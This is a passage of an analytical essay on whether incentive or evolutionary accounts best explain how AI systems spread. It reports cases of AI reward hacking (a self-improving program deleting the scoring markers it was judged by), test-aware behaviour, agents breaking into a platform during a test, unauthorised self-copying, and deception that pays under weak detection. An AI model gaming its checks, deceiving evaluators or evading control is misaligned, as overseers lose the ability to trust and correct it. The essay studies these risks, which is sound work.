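Companies train AI models on what audiences prefer, though they don't usually select AI agents by letting the unsuccessful ones go bankrupt. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training on audience preferences makes models less honest. The paper takes its name from Alexander's essay on multipolar traps.

El and Zou used two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the messages on the one most of the audience preferred. In a second version, that model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

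The table gives results for the second version. Gains are in percentage points above a 50% win rate against the untrained model. The last two columns show the share of messages that a separate model flagged for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain against untrained model | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
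| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The best-known result is in the fifth row, reported in the paper's abstract as a 7.5 percent boost in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation. Those last two pairs combine results from different training methods or models, so the matched figures in the table are a better guide.

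Harmful behavior increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and trait that El and Zou examined, even though they had instructed the models to remain truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media. Some increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen, for example, produced about four more misleading sales pitches per thousand, and it hardly gained any sales. The results were also weaker when El and Zou described the simulated audience with facts such as age and income instead of personal biographies. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, by an average of 18 and 19 percent, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

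Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. The training therefore made the descriptions more persuasive to people, but it doesn't follow that false claims persuaded them.

Filtering messages by audience preference can promote a trait that the audience would reject if it knew the facts. In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft and flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated customers judged only the pitches, so they could not tell that this detail was made up. El and Zou note that real customers could use outside knowledge to spot and penalize such details.

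An economist could easily explain this too. Sellers want sales, buyers can't check every claim, and someone other than the seller bears much of the cost. El and Zou offer this explanation themselves, writing that the public typically bears the costs of deception and disinformation and citing the economic literature on market failure. No one could have used either vocabulary to predict that Llama's disinformation on social media would fall.

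Calling a process "evolution" can even hide how it works. *Evolving Deception* (Ying et al., 2026) studies agents that bid for contracts and concludes that competition puts honest strategies at an evolutionary disadvantage. But those agents revised themselves, so the change was closer to learning from incentives than to selection.

Evolutionary models can, however, put numbers on the spread of hidden traits. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated models that hold many "beliefs," each with a score on a safety test and a true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm. If test scores and true values have a correlation of *ρ* and both follow a bell curve centered on zero, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

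1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/2π

Deceptive beliefs start at 25 percent of the total when test scores are uncorrelated with true value, and at about 10 percent when the correlation is 0.8. Models with higher scores then leave more descendants. With uncorrelated scores, deceptive beliefs grew to 35 percent of the total. In another version, a tenth of the available beliefs came from a group designed to score well but do harm, and deceptive beliefs ended up at 32 percent.

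In Eicher's model, stronger selection mostly changed how fast populations settled and had little effect on how deceptive they became. This is a reason to doubt Hendrycks's emphasis on the intensity of selection, at least where the main problem is a poor test. An economist would also expect a poor test to reward the wrong traits. Eicher's model adds an estimate of how far and how fast those traits would spread, though only under its simplified assumptions.

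### Unintended outcomes in economics

The belief that incentive language misses unintended outcomes may come from confusing incentives with intentions. Incentives can explain what each person does even if nobody wants the combined result. Externalities are the textbook example, because a factory owner can cause pollution without wanting it.

Schelling (1969) suggested that individual choices could lead to segregation, with "collective results that bear no close relation to individual intent." He compared this with how banks create money. If each bank keeps a tenth of its deposits and lends the rest, and borrowers' spending ends up in other banks, an initial deposit of $1,000 can support total deposits of $10,000. Each banker makes ordinary loans and doesn't need to know that the banking system is creating money.

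Incentives explain Gresham's law, another of his examples, although it looks much more like selection. If good and worn coins have the same legal value, people gain by keeping the good ones and spending the worn ones. The coins in circulation therefore get steadily worse, even though everyone would rather receive good ones.

Economists also recognize the effects of correlated traits. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, lists several sources of segregation besides individual choices about neighbors, including correlation with another variable that is not random. For example, if high rents keep poor families out of a neighborhood, and one ethnic group is poorer than another, the rents will separate the groups even if no landlord or tenant cares about ethnicity. In the same way, a price on one trait changed another in the token market.

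These models can also mislead, because a mechanism that could produce a pattern may not be the one that did. *The Schelling Model* (2012) praises Schelling's demonstration that individual actions can add up to something nobody wants, but says the model has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America. The same caution applies to AI markets, since Pilgrim's experiment shows only that selection can produce careless agents.

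### Explanation or a reason to look

As long as people choose which AI systems to use, selection language is mainly useful as a prompt to look for traits that spread alongside the ones those people pay for. Once someone has found such a trait, an incentive account can usually explain it. For example, the payment rule and the link between length and accuracy were enough to predict Pilgrim's result, and El and Zou's results are unsurprising because buyers could not check claims.

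The prompt is still useful, because someone who thinks only about motives may stop looking after finding that nobody has a bad one. But it can also lead people to look for the wrong problem. Pilgrim and colleagues say that their brief, inaccurate agents resemble Hendrycks's selfish ones. A safety team that took this to mean the agents were self-interested might look for scheming, and would find none, when the problem was a price list that didn't account for errors.

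Selection language explains more than incentive language when a change doesn't depend on anyone responding to rewards. Farmers could replace foragers through births and deaths alone, and a harmless-looking fault could spread because it belonged to a successful lineage. In such cases, a complete list of aims and rewards leaves out part of the cause. Adding birth rates or lines of descent to an incentive account would mean adding selection to it.

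Researchers could test how much the language itself helps by giving two groups of forecasters the same facts about a simulated market, described to one group in terms of payments and to the other in terms of variation and copying. Both groups would predict which unpriced traits will change. If the second group predicted better, selection language would be helping people see something they would otherwise miss. The test would be most informative if, unlike Pilgrim and colleagues, the researchers didn't already know which traits were correlated.

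## Do incentive accounts fail once AI systems influence their own spread?

Incentive accounts can still explain much when AI systems influence their own spread, but they fail where nobody chooses which systems to copy. So far the actors with incentives have been people, such as buyers, developers and investors. AI systems could weaken these people's role. A chatbot can influence the customer who decides whether to renew it, an AI system can design its own successor, and a program could spread from computer to computer without anyone's approval.

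| Situation | Whose aims would explain the spread | What those aims may leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| People choose what to copy, but AI systems influence their judgment | Users, sellers and developers | Why the systems are so persuasive |
| AI systems plan their successors | The people who supply the computers, and perhaps the AI systems | Where the AI systems' aims come from |
| Variants spread without anyone choosing them | Nobody's | Why some variants outlast others |

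### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry began a debate in the journal PNAS about how close AI is to spreading outside human control. They discussed "evolvable AI," meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Humans control reproduction in the breeder scenarios described earlier, but that control erodes in ecosystem scenarios. Müller and colleagues warn that even very simple self-copying programs reliably develop cheating, parasitism and deception in these ecosystem scenarios.

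One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The programs had no desires and no programmer wanted parasites, but Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra produced them, and then parasites of those parasites.

An incentive account fits breeder scenarios well, so it matters whether AI will stay in them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why Müller and colleagues doubt that it will. Farmers have mostly bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control, such as milk yield. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people have more of that ability.

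Boudry replied in PNAS that AI is domesticated, not feral. Feral animals descend from domesticated ones but breed without human control. He notes that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. This is a fair answer to the claim that ability always brings a desire for power. But a chess program can only play chess, so it has no way to resist its owners.

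They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that improves its own code. It picks a program from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests that version on coding problems. Müller and colleagues think methods like this are bringing AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry classes it as breeding, because people chose the tests that largely determine which programs have offspring.

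Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls the whole process. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and a platform may select for engagement even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry answers that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan. I think he is right that having many selectors doesn't make selection blind. An incentive account would only need to include more actors, though their combined choices might still produce a result that none of them wanted.

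In July, Müller and colleagues replied that one scenario could lead to the other. They argue that an AI system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which it could use to acquire new abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. They add that some AI systems have already copied themselves without authorization, though not yet as a result of evolution. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and differ mainly on how soon it might happen.

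Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how to measure the distance. They would ask of any AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" and answer by checking whether it can create new instances, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, how these vary, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world.

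Their list of selection pressures includes market performance and engagement as well as survival and evasion. A system could therefore meet all five criteria while customers still made every decision about which versions to keep. Judging whether an incentive account would work also requires knowing who can stop a version from being copied, and whether they do.

### Influence over human judgment

Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for sweetness or cannabis for potency. Boudry thinks the question adds nothing, because human tastes explain both cases. Similarly, he thinks AI systems bred to hold people's attention may do harm, as cigarettes do, but that the harm comes from people seeking profit.

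However, an AI system can recommend a product, write the review and even make the purchase, whereas a sugar beet can't advise a farmer on which beet to plant. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of descriptions of products, research papers and films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the AI-written description, and did so more often than human judges.

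This bias could help AI spread. Suppose AI assistants make 40 percent of purchases and pick the product with the AI-written description 70 percent of the time, while human shoppers have no preference. Of two otherwise identical products, the one with the AI-written description gets 58 percent of sales (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5). That is 38 percent more than its rival, so the rival's maker has a good reason to use AI too.

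The sellers' incentives explain why they adopt AI, but not why the assistants are biased. Probably nobody wanted the bias. A selection account wouldn't explain it either, unless biased assistants had spread because of their bias. To predict what sellers will do, an economist can treat the bias as a fact about demand, like a fashion among shoppers.

Influence over people is harder to treat this way, since their choices are supposed to show what they want. Suppose 60 percent of customers renew an assistant after asking it whether to renew, but only 45 percent renew after asking an independent adviser. The 15-point gap is due to who gave the advice. The customers' reasons still explain their decisions, but some of those reasons came from the product.

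How the gap arose determines whether anyone else's aims explain it. If the seller trained the assistant to argue for its own renewal, the seller's desire for profit explains the gap. But the seller may only have kept the versions that customers renewed most, without knowing why customers renewed them. In that case, self-serving advice spread because it led customers to renew, and finding this out would require comparing the versions. People's support could even be the main thing AI systems compete for, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

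*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) extends the idea of mutual influence, arguing that people and AI may come to depend on each other so much that selection acts on them as a unit. For example, some small business owners might make every decision together with an AI system. If some of these pairs survived and others failed, studying each partner's aims separately could miss what made a pair successful. This is speculative, and studying human business partners separately could miss the same thing, yet economists do not usually treat them as a single organism.

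### AI systems as designers

Boudry and Friederich had already considered what would happen if AI systems took over the design of their successors. They argue that selection would not be blind even without human breeders, because an intelligent system could decide which features to develop, keep and remove. It might direct its own evolution far better than humans have directed their own. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent system would submit to a "bumbling process" of unguided evolution.

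AI systems already do some of this design work, though mostly on human instructions. Models now write much of the research code at leading laboratories. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, cutting training time by 1 percent. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's own training. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models also generate and evaluate training data, but that most attempts at autonomous self-improvement soon level off.

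In these examples, human incentives explain most of what happened. Google wanted cheaper training, and its engineers set the measure of success. People also decide when a new model may start work on the next one, as Anthropic does by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research.

But suppose AI systems made these decisions themselves. Boudry and Friederich's argument is convincing for a single system that controls all of its successors, but less so for many systems that compete for computers. Each could plan its successors carefully and still have no control over which plans led to the most copies. Boudry and Friederich write that intelligence can direct both variation and selection, and they consider directing selection more important. A system that designs its successor directs variation, but it directs selection only if it can also stop its rivals from spreading.

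Suppose every AI system follows a rule against deceiving people and tries to pass it on, but each redesign has a 1 percent chance of losing the rule by accident. After 50 generations, about 60 percent of systems will still have the rule. If systems without it also leave 10 percent more copies per generation, only about 5 percent will still have it, even though every designer wanted to keep the rule and most succeeded each time.

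An incentive account that treats AI systems as designers also requires them to have aims. Boudry denies that current systems have aims in the relevant sense. He writes that they want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them and would wait for instructions forever. He contrasts this with the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and include self-preservation.

But a system could have aims that help predict its behavior without having an animal's drives. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that they seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test was scored. No one had asked for this. Describing the agents as trying to get a good score makes sense of their behavior, just as describing a company as trying to make money makes sense of its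 behavior. An incentive account can therefore include AI systems as actors, as long as they behave consistently enough for such descriptions to predict what they do.

### Harris's model of self-designing AI

Harris sets aside what AI systems want. In his model, each program designs its successors with fixed probabilities that depend only on the program and the computer it runs on. People can't change these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power to give each program's successors, and this amount is the program's fitness. Because there are far more possible programs than anyone could run, Harris assumes that the same design never comes up twice, so the programs form a tree that keeps branching.

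Long-term success in this model depends on a program's whole line of descendants. If one unit of a program leads to *Z*(*s*) units of descendants after *s* generations, its "lineage exponent" is

*g* = lim *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows

This exponent is the line's long-run average growth factor per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. Starting from one unit each, A's line has 3 units after one generation and stays there. B's line has 1 unit after one generation but about 3.4 after four, and keeps growing. The exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so B's line takes over.

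Someone who allocates computing power by current performance would prefer A. That person's reasons would explain each allocation, but we would also need to know what A and B tend to design to predict which line would win.

Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program designs only one successor, there are no alternatives to select from, and each successor may be worse than its parent until fitness approaches zero. In biology, Fisher's theorem guarantees that average fitness won't fall if there is no mutation, but redesigning a program is a very large mutation. In terms of the Price equation, the change within lineages can outweigh the effect of selection.

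Harris then adds a condition he calls locking. Every program must have some minimum probability, *η*, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only makes more copies of itself. A good design can then survive even if all its other descendants are failures. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges on the highest value that any line can reach or approach.

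For example, suppose locked copies with a fitness of 2 make up 1 percent of a population, and everything else grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation. After 16 generations, the locked copies will be about half of the population. If a better design turns up later, its locked copies will replace the earlier ones in the same way.

A weaker condition, that every program has some minimum chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, is not enough. It puts a lower bound on the population's long-run growth, but less fit side branches can keep average fitness fluctuating forever. Locking isn't enough either if fitness has no upper limit, because new programs could keep appearing that outgrow all earlier ones but whose offspring mostly fail. With *η* at 10 percent, programs with zero fitness could repeatedly make up almost 90 percent of the population, even as average fitness rose. That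 would be a serious problem if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

### Deception that pays

High fitness is good for people only if people reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two independently inherited traits, real capability and the ability to deceive the people who judge the programs. With locking and limited fitness, selection pushes both traits to their maximum, because the highest possible total requires the highest value of each.

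Suppose capability can add up to 8 to fitness and deception up to 3. A fully capable, honest program scores 8, and an equally capable deceiver scores 11. If deceivers start as 1 percent of the two groups combined, they outnumber the honest programs by the fifteenth generation. A deceiver that gets only 6 from capability would score 9, so it would also spread faster than the best honest program, at least until a more capable deceiver appeared.

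This result helps answer an objection from Boudry and Friederich. Hendrycks and others worry that a selfish AI system would hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is nearly circular, because the system would have to be selfish already. They say a truly Darwinian story would need deception to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. In Harris's model, deception builds up without any prior selfishness, as long as it is heritable and increases fitness.

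Boudry argues that deception doesn't currently increase a program's fitness, because laboratories retrain models that seem deceptive. If evaluators caught deception often enough, it would reduce fitness and Harris's model would predict honest programs. But retraining penalizes only the deception that people notice. Suppose people detect a tenth of deceptive acts, and each detection reduces a program's fitness by five times what a successful deception adds. Deception still increases fitness on average, since 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 5. At that detection rate, it would reduce fitness only if the loss were more than nine times the gain.

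Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, though he accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. Something like this happened when Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried using their Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce cases in which a program falsely claimed to have run a tool. One program got a perfect score by removing the markers the scoring code used to detect such claims. People had set the criterion, as Boudry says, but it did not measure what they wanted.

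The part of Harris's model about deception is easy to restate in terms of incentives. People want capable systems but can't always tell capability from a good impression, so they reward both, as in the earlier argument about traits that buyers cannot detect. Restating the part about lineages this way leaves more out, because nobody in the model chooses what the programs design. Human aims determine each program's fitness, but which programs there are to reward depends on what earlier programs tend to design.

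Real AI development also differs from the model in ways that could change its results. Harris leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic behavior and people's reactions to what they see. His tree also excludes merging, in which developers combine several models into one. Gilestro (2026) compares merging to sexual reproduction in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. Training a new model on the average of its parents' outputs canceled the advantage of having several parents. Keeping each parent's strongest contribution preserved the advantage, and merged language models did better than any of their parents. Where developers merge models often, a good design's best features can survive in other models even if its own line dies out.

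### Variants that nobody chooses

Incentives explain the least when copying doesn't require anyone's decision. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Richards, 2026) describes an experiment that began with random 32-byte programs, none of which could copy itself. The programs changed at random and interacted in pairs, and eventually some copied themselves, though no one had written a program that could. Programs that solved a mathematical problem got more chances to interact, and this reward sped up the evolution of compact, reliable copiers.

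When Richards limited the programs' use of resources, some evolved to stop early while their answers were being checked but to keep running during interactions, when they could copy themselves. They behaved differently when tested, though they had no concept of a test. Nobody's aims explain this behavior, since Richards's aims explain only the rules of the experiment, and a 32-byte program is too simple to be usefully described as having aims.

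Efforts to stop such programs could also change them. Müller and colleagues argue that imperfect control favors whatever evades it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose a self-copying program has spread to a million computers, and one copy in a thousand is hard to detect. Each cleanup removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies and half of the evasive ones. After two cleanups, about 100 ordinary copies and 250 evasive ones remain. If these multiply back to a million in the same proportions, the next cleanup will miss about 36 percent of them, compared with 1 percent in the first.

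The defenders' aims explain why there were cleanups, but the defenders wanted to remove every copy and ended up with a population that is harder to remove. Adding the programs' incentives doesn't explain this result, since the evasive copies need not have expected a cleanup or responded to it. They were already different before the cleanups, which removed the other copies.

Boudry accepts that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate, but he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and decades of computer viruses have not destroyed the internet. However, he and Friederich note elsewhere that most computer viruses have no source of variation, and they therefore class them as marginal cases of natural selection. Most viruses improve only when a hacker improves them, so their history is weak evidence about programs that could improve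 without a hacker.

A reader of Boudry's essay offered a more reassuring comparison with feral dogs, which still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them because people bred their ancestors to be friendly. AI systems that escaped human control would likewise start with the traits their developers had given them. How long these traits lasted would depend on whether they slowed copying. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that AI systems might not have to wait for useful mutations, because they could look for the code they needed and add it to themselves. If so, they could lose inherited restraints much faster than dogs do.

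Traits can also spread or vanish by chance. Gilestro shows that retraining a simple model on its parent's output follows the same mathematics as genetic drift, the random change in a population's genes. Suppose one answer in 200 from a model includes a warning, and its successor learns from 300 of these answers. There is a 22 percent chance that none of them includes the warning, and the successor may then never give it. Developers can restore what was lost by adding real data, and the result depends on the number of real examples, not their share of the total. The developers' incentives explain why they reused the output, but the warning was lost by chance rather than through incentives or selection.

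### Where preferences come from

The strongest argument against the restatement applies even when every AI system acts on clear aims. To explain an action by incentives, we have to know what the actor wants. If competition among AI systems also determines what they want, their preferences need explaining too. It could be true that AI systems collect computing power because they value it, but this explanation leaves out that systems that didn't value it left few copies. Assadi's imagined settlers, whose values changed as they spread through space, raised the same problem.

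Economists also study preferences that change. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy describe people who know that using something today will make them want it more tomorrow, and who take this into account. Someone deciding whether to try a flattering chatbot might reason this way. Becker and Murphy's consumer can judge whether a habit is worth acquiring because her more basic preferences stay the same. But an AI system whose basic aims come from training had no earlier preferences by which to choose those aims.

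A closer parallel is *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), in which Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier model parents who want their children to share their tastes. The same mathematics could apply to AI systems that design successors. Suppose a share *x* of systems value caution and succeed in passing this on with probability *a*, while the others pass on their own aims with probability *b*. When a system fails, its successor picks up the aims of a randomly chosen system. If every system has one successor, the share of cautious systems changes each generation by

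*x*(1 − *x*)(*a* − *b*)

With *a* at 60 percent and *b* at 10 percent, a cautious minority of 20 percent grows to 28 percent, then 38 percent, then half. If the designers work harder at passing on caution because they care about it more, their aims completely explain this growth. But the equation has the same form as the replicator equation, because both track how fast each kind of system spreads. The equation also doesn't explain why the first cautious systems cared so much about their successors.

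Other economists have let success determine which preferences spread. In Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari's 1992 model, people act on their preferences, but those preferences become more common only if they bring material gains. A preference for something other than profit can spread under this rule, because people who hold it may earn more than people who seek only profit.

Suppose AI agents now run the two firms from the earlier example, where each firm produces 30 units and earns 900 if both seek profit. If one agent is aggressive and always produces 45 units, a profit-seeking rival will cut back to 22.5. The aggressive agent then earns about 1,013 and its rival about 506. If both are aggressive, neither earns anything.

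If agents meet at random and the more profitable kind leaves more copies, aggressive agents will spread until they make up about 18 percent of the population, at which point they earn the same on average as the other agents. Each agent's goals can then explain its output, but the 18 percent share comes from the different rates at which the two kinds multiplied.

The restatement might still hold if someone had chosen the agents. John Vickers showed in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985) that owners can gain by hiring managers who care about something besides profit. An owner who understood the market might choose an aggressive agent to make rivals retreat. The owner's desire for profit would then explain why the agent isn't interested in profit.

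The objection therefore depends on how preferences change, and in particular on whether someone with aims of their own selected the new preferences and knew roughly what they were selecting. Developers who can inspect and change their systems' aims meet this condition. An AI system that designs its successor may meet it too, but we then have to explain its aims and those of the system that designed it. If we trace the aims back far enough, we may reach a developer who chose them, or a mistake in some earlier redesign that happened to leave more copies. In the second case, incentives would still help us predict what the resulting systems would do, but economists who want to explain why those systems outnumber the others would have to put selection into their models, as Güth and Yaari did.

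## Do evolutionary accounts make AI outcomes seem inevitable and excuse those responsible?

People set many of the conditions under which AI systems spread, so even if natural selection determines what those systems become, it doesn't follow that nobody can prevent a bad outcome or that nobody deserves the blame for one. But readers of evolutionary accounts may draw these conclusions anyway, and politicians and companies already use similar claims about competition to argue against regulation.

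### Strong and weak technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. In the strong form, human choices make no lasting difference, because once a machine is possible, somebody will build it and everyone else will adapt. In the weak form, technology makes some outcomes much cheaper or more profitable than others, but people can still choose differently if they are willing to pay for it. The historian Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum is an example of the weak form. Engineers can build a new electricity network in many ways, but changing its design becomes very expensive once it has power stations, trained staff and millions of customers.

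Scholars mostly use "determinist" as a criticism, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended the idea in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He treats it as a family of claims that technology tends to develop independently of anyone's wishes, to shape society, or both. One could accept only the second claim, for example, by thinking that a government was free not to build a motorway but that the motorway then largely determined where people lived.

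Dafoe also argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, mainly because they study different scales. Critics tend to study single inventions closely. In a 1984 study, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed that early cyclists disagreed about what a bicycle was for. Young men liked high-wheeled machines because they were fast and daring, while other riders wanted something safer, and it took years for one design to win. Someone studying two centuries of transport would hardly notice this dispute.

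Dafoe attributes the larger pattern to military and economic competition. Societies can arrange their technology as they like, but those that choose less productive or less powerful arrangements fall behind. Suppose a technology adds one percentage point a year to economic growth. A country that refuses it will be about 5 percent poorer than an otherwise identical rival after five years, a loss it may accept. After 70 years, the rival's economy will be twice as large.

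How long a society can resist competitive pressure also depends on its neighbors. In the seventeenth century, Japan's rulers restricted the making of guns. They could do this because the country was at peace and had few dealings with foreign powers. After American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, Japan began to rearm with modern weapons. Competition had narrowed its choices, but the Japanese still decided how to respond.

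Dafoe presents this mechanism as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism. It also covers cases in which social groups shape technology, so explaining technological change by selection doesn't in itself imply determinism. If the spread of an AI system depends on users' tastes or a regulator's rules, people can redirect it by changing either. The path becomes nearly fixed only if the selection environment rewards the same thing everywhere and nobody can change the rewards.

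### The people behind "selection favors"

The sentence "Selection favors loosely constrained agents" doesn't mention any people. In practice, a developer removes a constraint, an investor pays for the work, customers buy the product and a legislature permits the sale. Each of them could have acted differently, though they would have given something up. Critics of evolutionary language worry that leaving these people out makes their decisions look like natural events that no one controls.

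Some passages in Hendrycks's paper justify this worry. To show that harmful ideas can spread, he describes Nazism as "a meme that drove its hosts to propagate it" and says it drove people to do terrible things. He surely doesn't mean to excuse the Nazis, but read literally, his wording treats the idea as the agent and the Nazis as its carriers. His claim that only the intensity of selection remains in doubt also sounds fatalistic.

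Elsewhere Hendrycks rejects fatalism. He says that global coordination could "thwart natural selection," and that people gave up control over AI voluntarily because they were competing to build the most impressive models. He also criticizes technologists who regard the replacement of humans by AI as natural or even desirable, such as the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who finds it acceptable that humans will not remain "the crown of creation." Hendrycks answers that they confuse evolution with progress. Even if they were right about the goal, he adds, their future civilization would lose at most a few galaxies a year by slowing down, which is trivial next to the risk of ruining everything by rushing.

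So his considered view is conditional, like Assadi's. He thinks selection will produce selfish AI if competition continues and nobody intervenes successfully. This is weak determinism, although someone who read only the paper's title might mistake it for the strong form.

Even when Hendrycks stresses competitive pressure, he describes people making decisions. He imagines leaders in a war who think that giving AI weapons more power carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, while holding back means certain defeat. He says that rational actors may take the risk, even though it could kill everyone on Earth.

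If giving AI more power would certainly prevent defeat but carried a 10 percent risk of losing control, the leaders should do it only if losing control would be less than ten times as bad as losing the war. Leaders who counted the lives of people in neutral countries would probably refuse. If both sides take the same gamble and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 percent, and neither side can be sure of avoiding defeat. The situation explains why the leaders are tempted, but what they do also depends on how much they care about everyone else.

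### "Any firm in our place would have done it"

An incentive account includes the people who made the decisions, but it can excuse them in a different way. If every AI company stood to gain by shortening its safety tests, a company that did so can seem to have behaved normally. The company might say that any firm in its place would have done the same, and that may even be true.

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses in 1956. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. An AI company under competitive pressure could offer either.

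A company usually justifies staying in the AI race by saying that a less careful company would otherwise take its place. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can get a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams objected to the idea that George should obviously accept, because it gives no weight to George's own convictions. But even if George should take the job, it is because he will work less zealously than the other man. Similarly, a company that justifies its place in the race by its caution loses that justification if it becomes as careless as its least careful rival.

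How much competitive pressure excuses a company depends on what it would have lost by refusing. The common law recognizes duress as a defense to many crimes, but generally only when someone has threatened death or serious injury, so a threat to profits isn't enough. A company that would have lost two months' lead has a very weak excuse. One that would have gone bankrupt has a somewhat better one, though its staff could have found other jobs. Amodei's decision to delay Anthropic's next model is some evidence that a leading developer can slow down and survive, at least for six weeks.

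Saying that others do the same does not help much either. In March 1928, coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey while tugs without working radios were towing them. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court still held the owner of the tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

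### Small contributions and many hands

A company might also say that its restraint would have achieved nothing. To justify that, it would have to be nearly certain about what its rivals would do, and companies rarely are. Suppose releasing a system will do $10 billion of harm, and there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will cause the same harm if the company holds back. Holding back still prevents $1 billion of harm on average.

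Sometimes one actor's contribution is too small to notice. Jonathan Glover (1975) imagined a hundred bandits who descend on a village, where each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can feel the loss of one bean, but they all go as hungry as before. It would be absurd to call the bandits innocent because they changed their method. Derek Parfit argued more generally in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. The same reasoning applies if twenty AI developers each cut their testing by an amount that makes no detectable difference.

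Responsibility can also be hard to assign inside a company. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, named this "the problem of many hands." Suppose an engineer turns off a safeguard for an experiment, a manager approves the schedule, and a board sets the target that makes the schedule tight. If an accident follows, none of them decided to cause it. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed and could have known, rather than blame only the person at the top or spread the blame evenly over the whole organization.

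Selection makes it harder to assign responsibility because some of the people who contribute to an outcome may never meet. A customer who cancels a subscription to a slow, careful product does little or nothing wrong, but thousands of cancellations may teach companies that being careful is unprofitable. Blaming each customer seems pointless, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody has to act.

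In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young argues that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares a responsibility to help change it, whether or not they deserve blame for it. Her main example is clothing made in sweatshops, where factory owners say that competition prevents them from paying more, and shoppers are just looking for affordable clothes. She argues that people with more power over the system, or more to gain from it, have a greater responsibility. In the foreword, Martha Nussbaum objects that people who neglect this duty for long enough do come to deserve blame.

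These arguments suggest that competitive pressure can reduce a company's blame for a particular act while increasing its duty to change the conditions that produced the pressure. A small start-up can do little about the pace of AI development, but a leading developer can publish what it knows, support common rules and offer to slow down if others will. If it says competition forces it to cut corners and then lobbies against rules that would also bind its competitors, its excuse is hard to believe.

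### The race as an argument against rules

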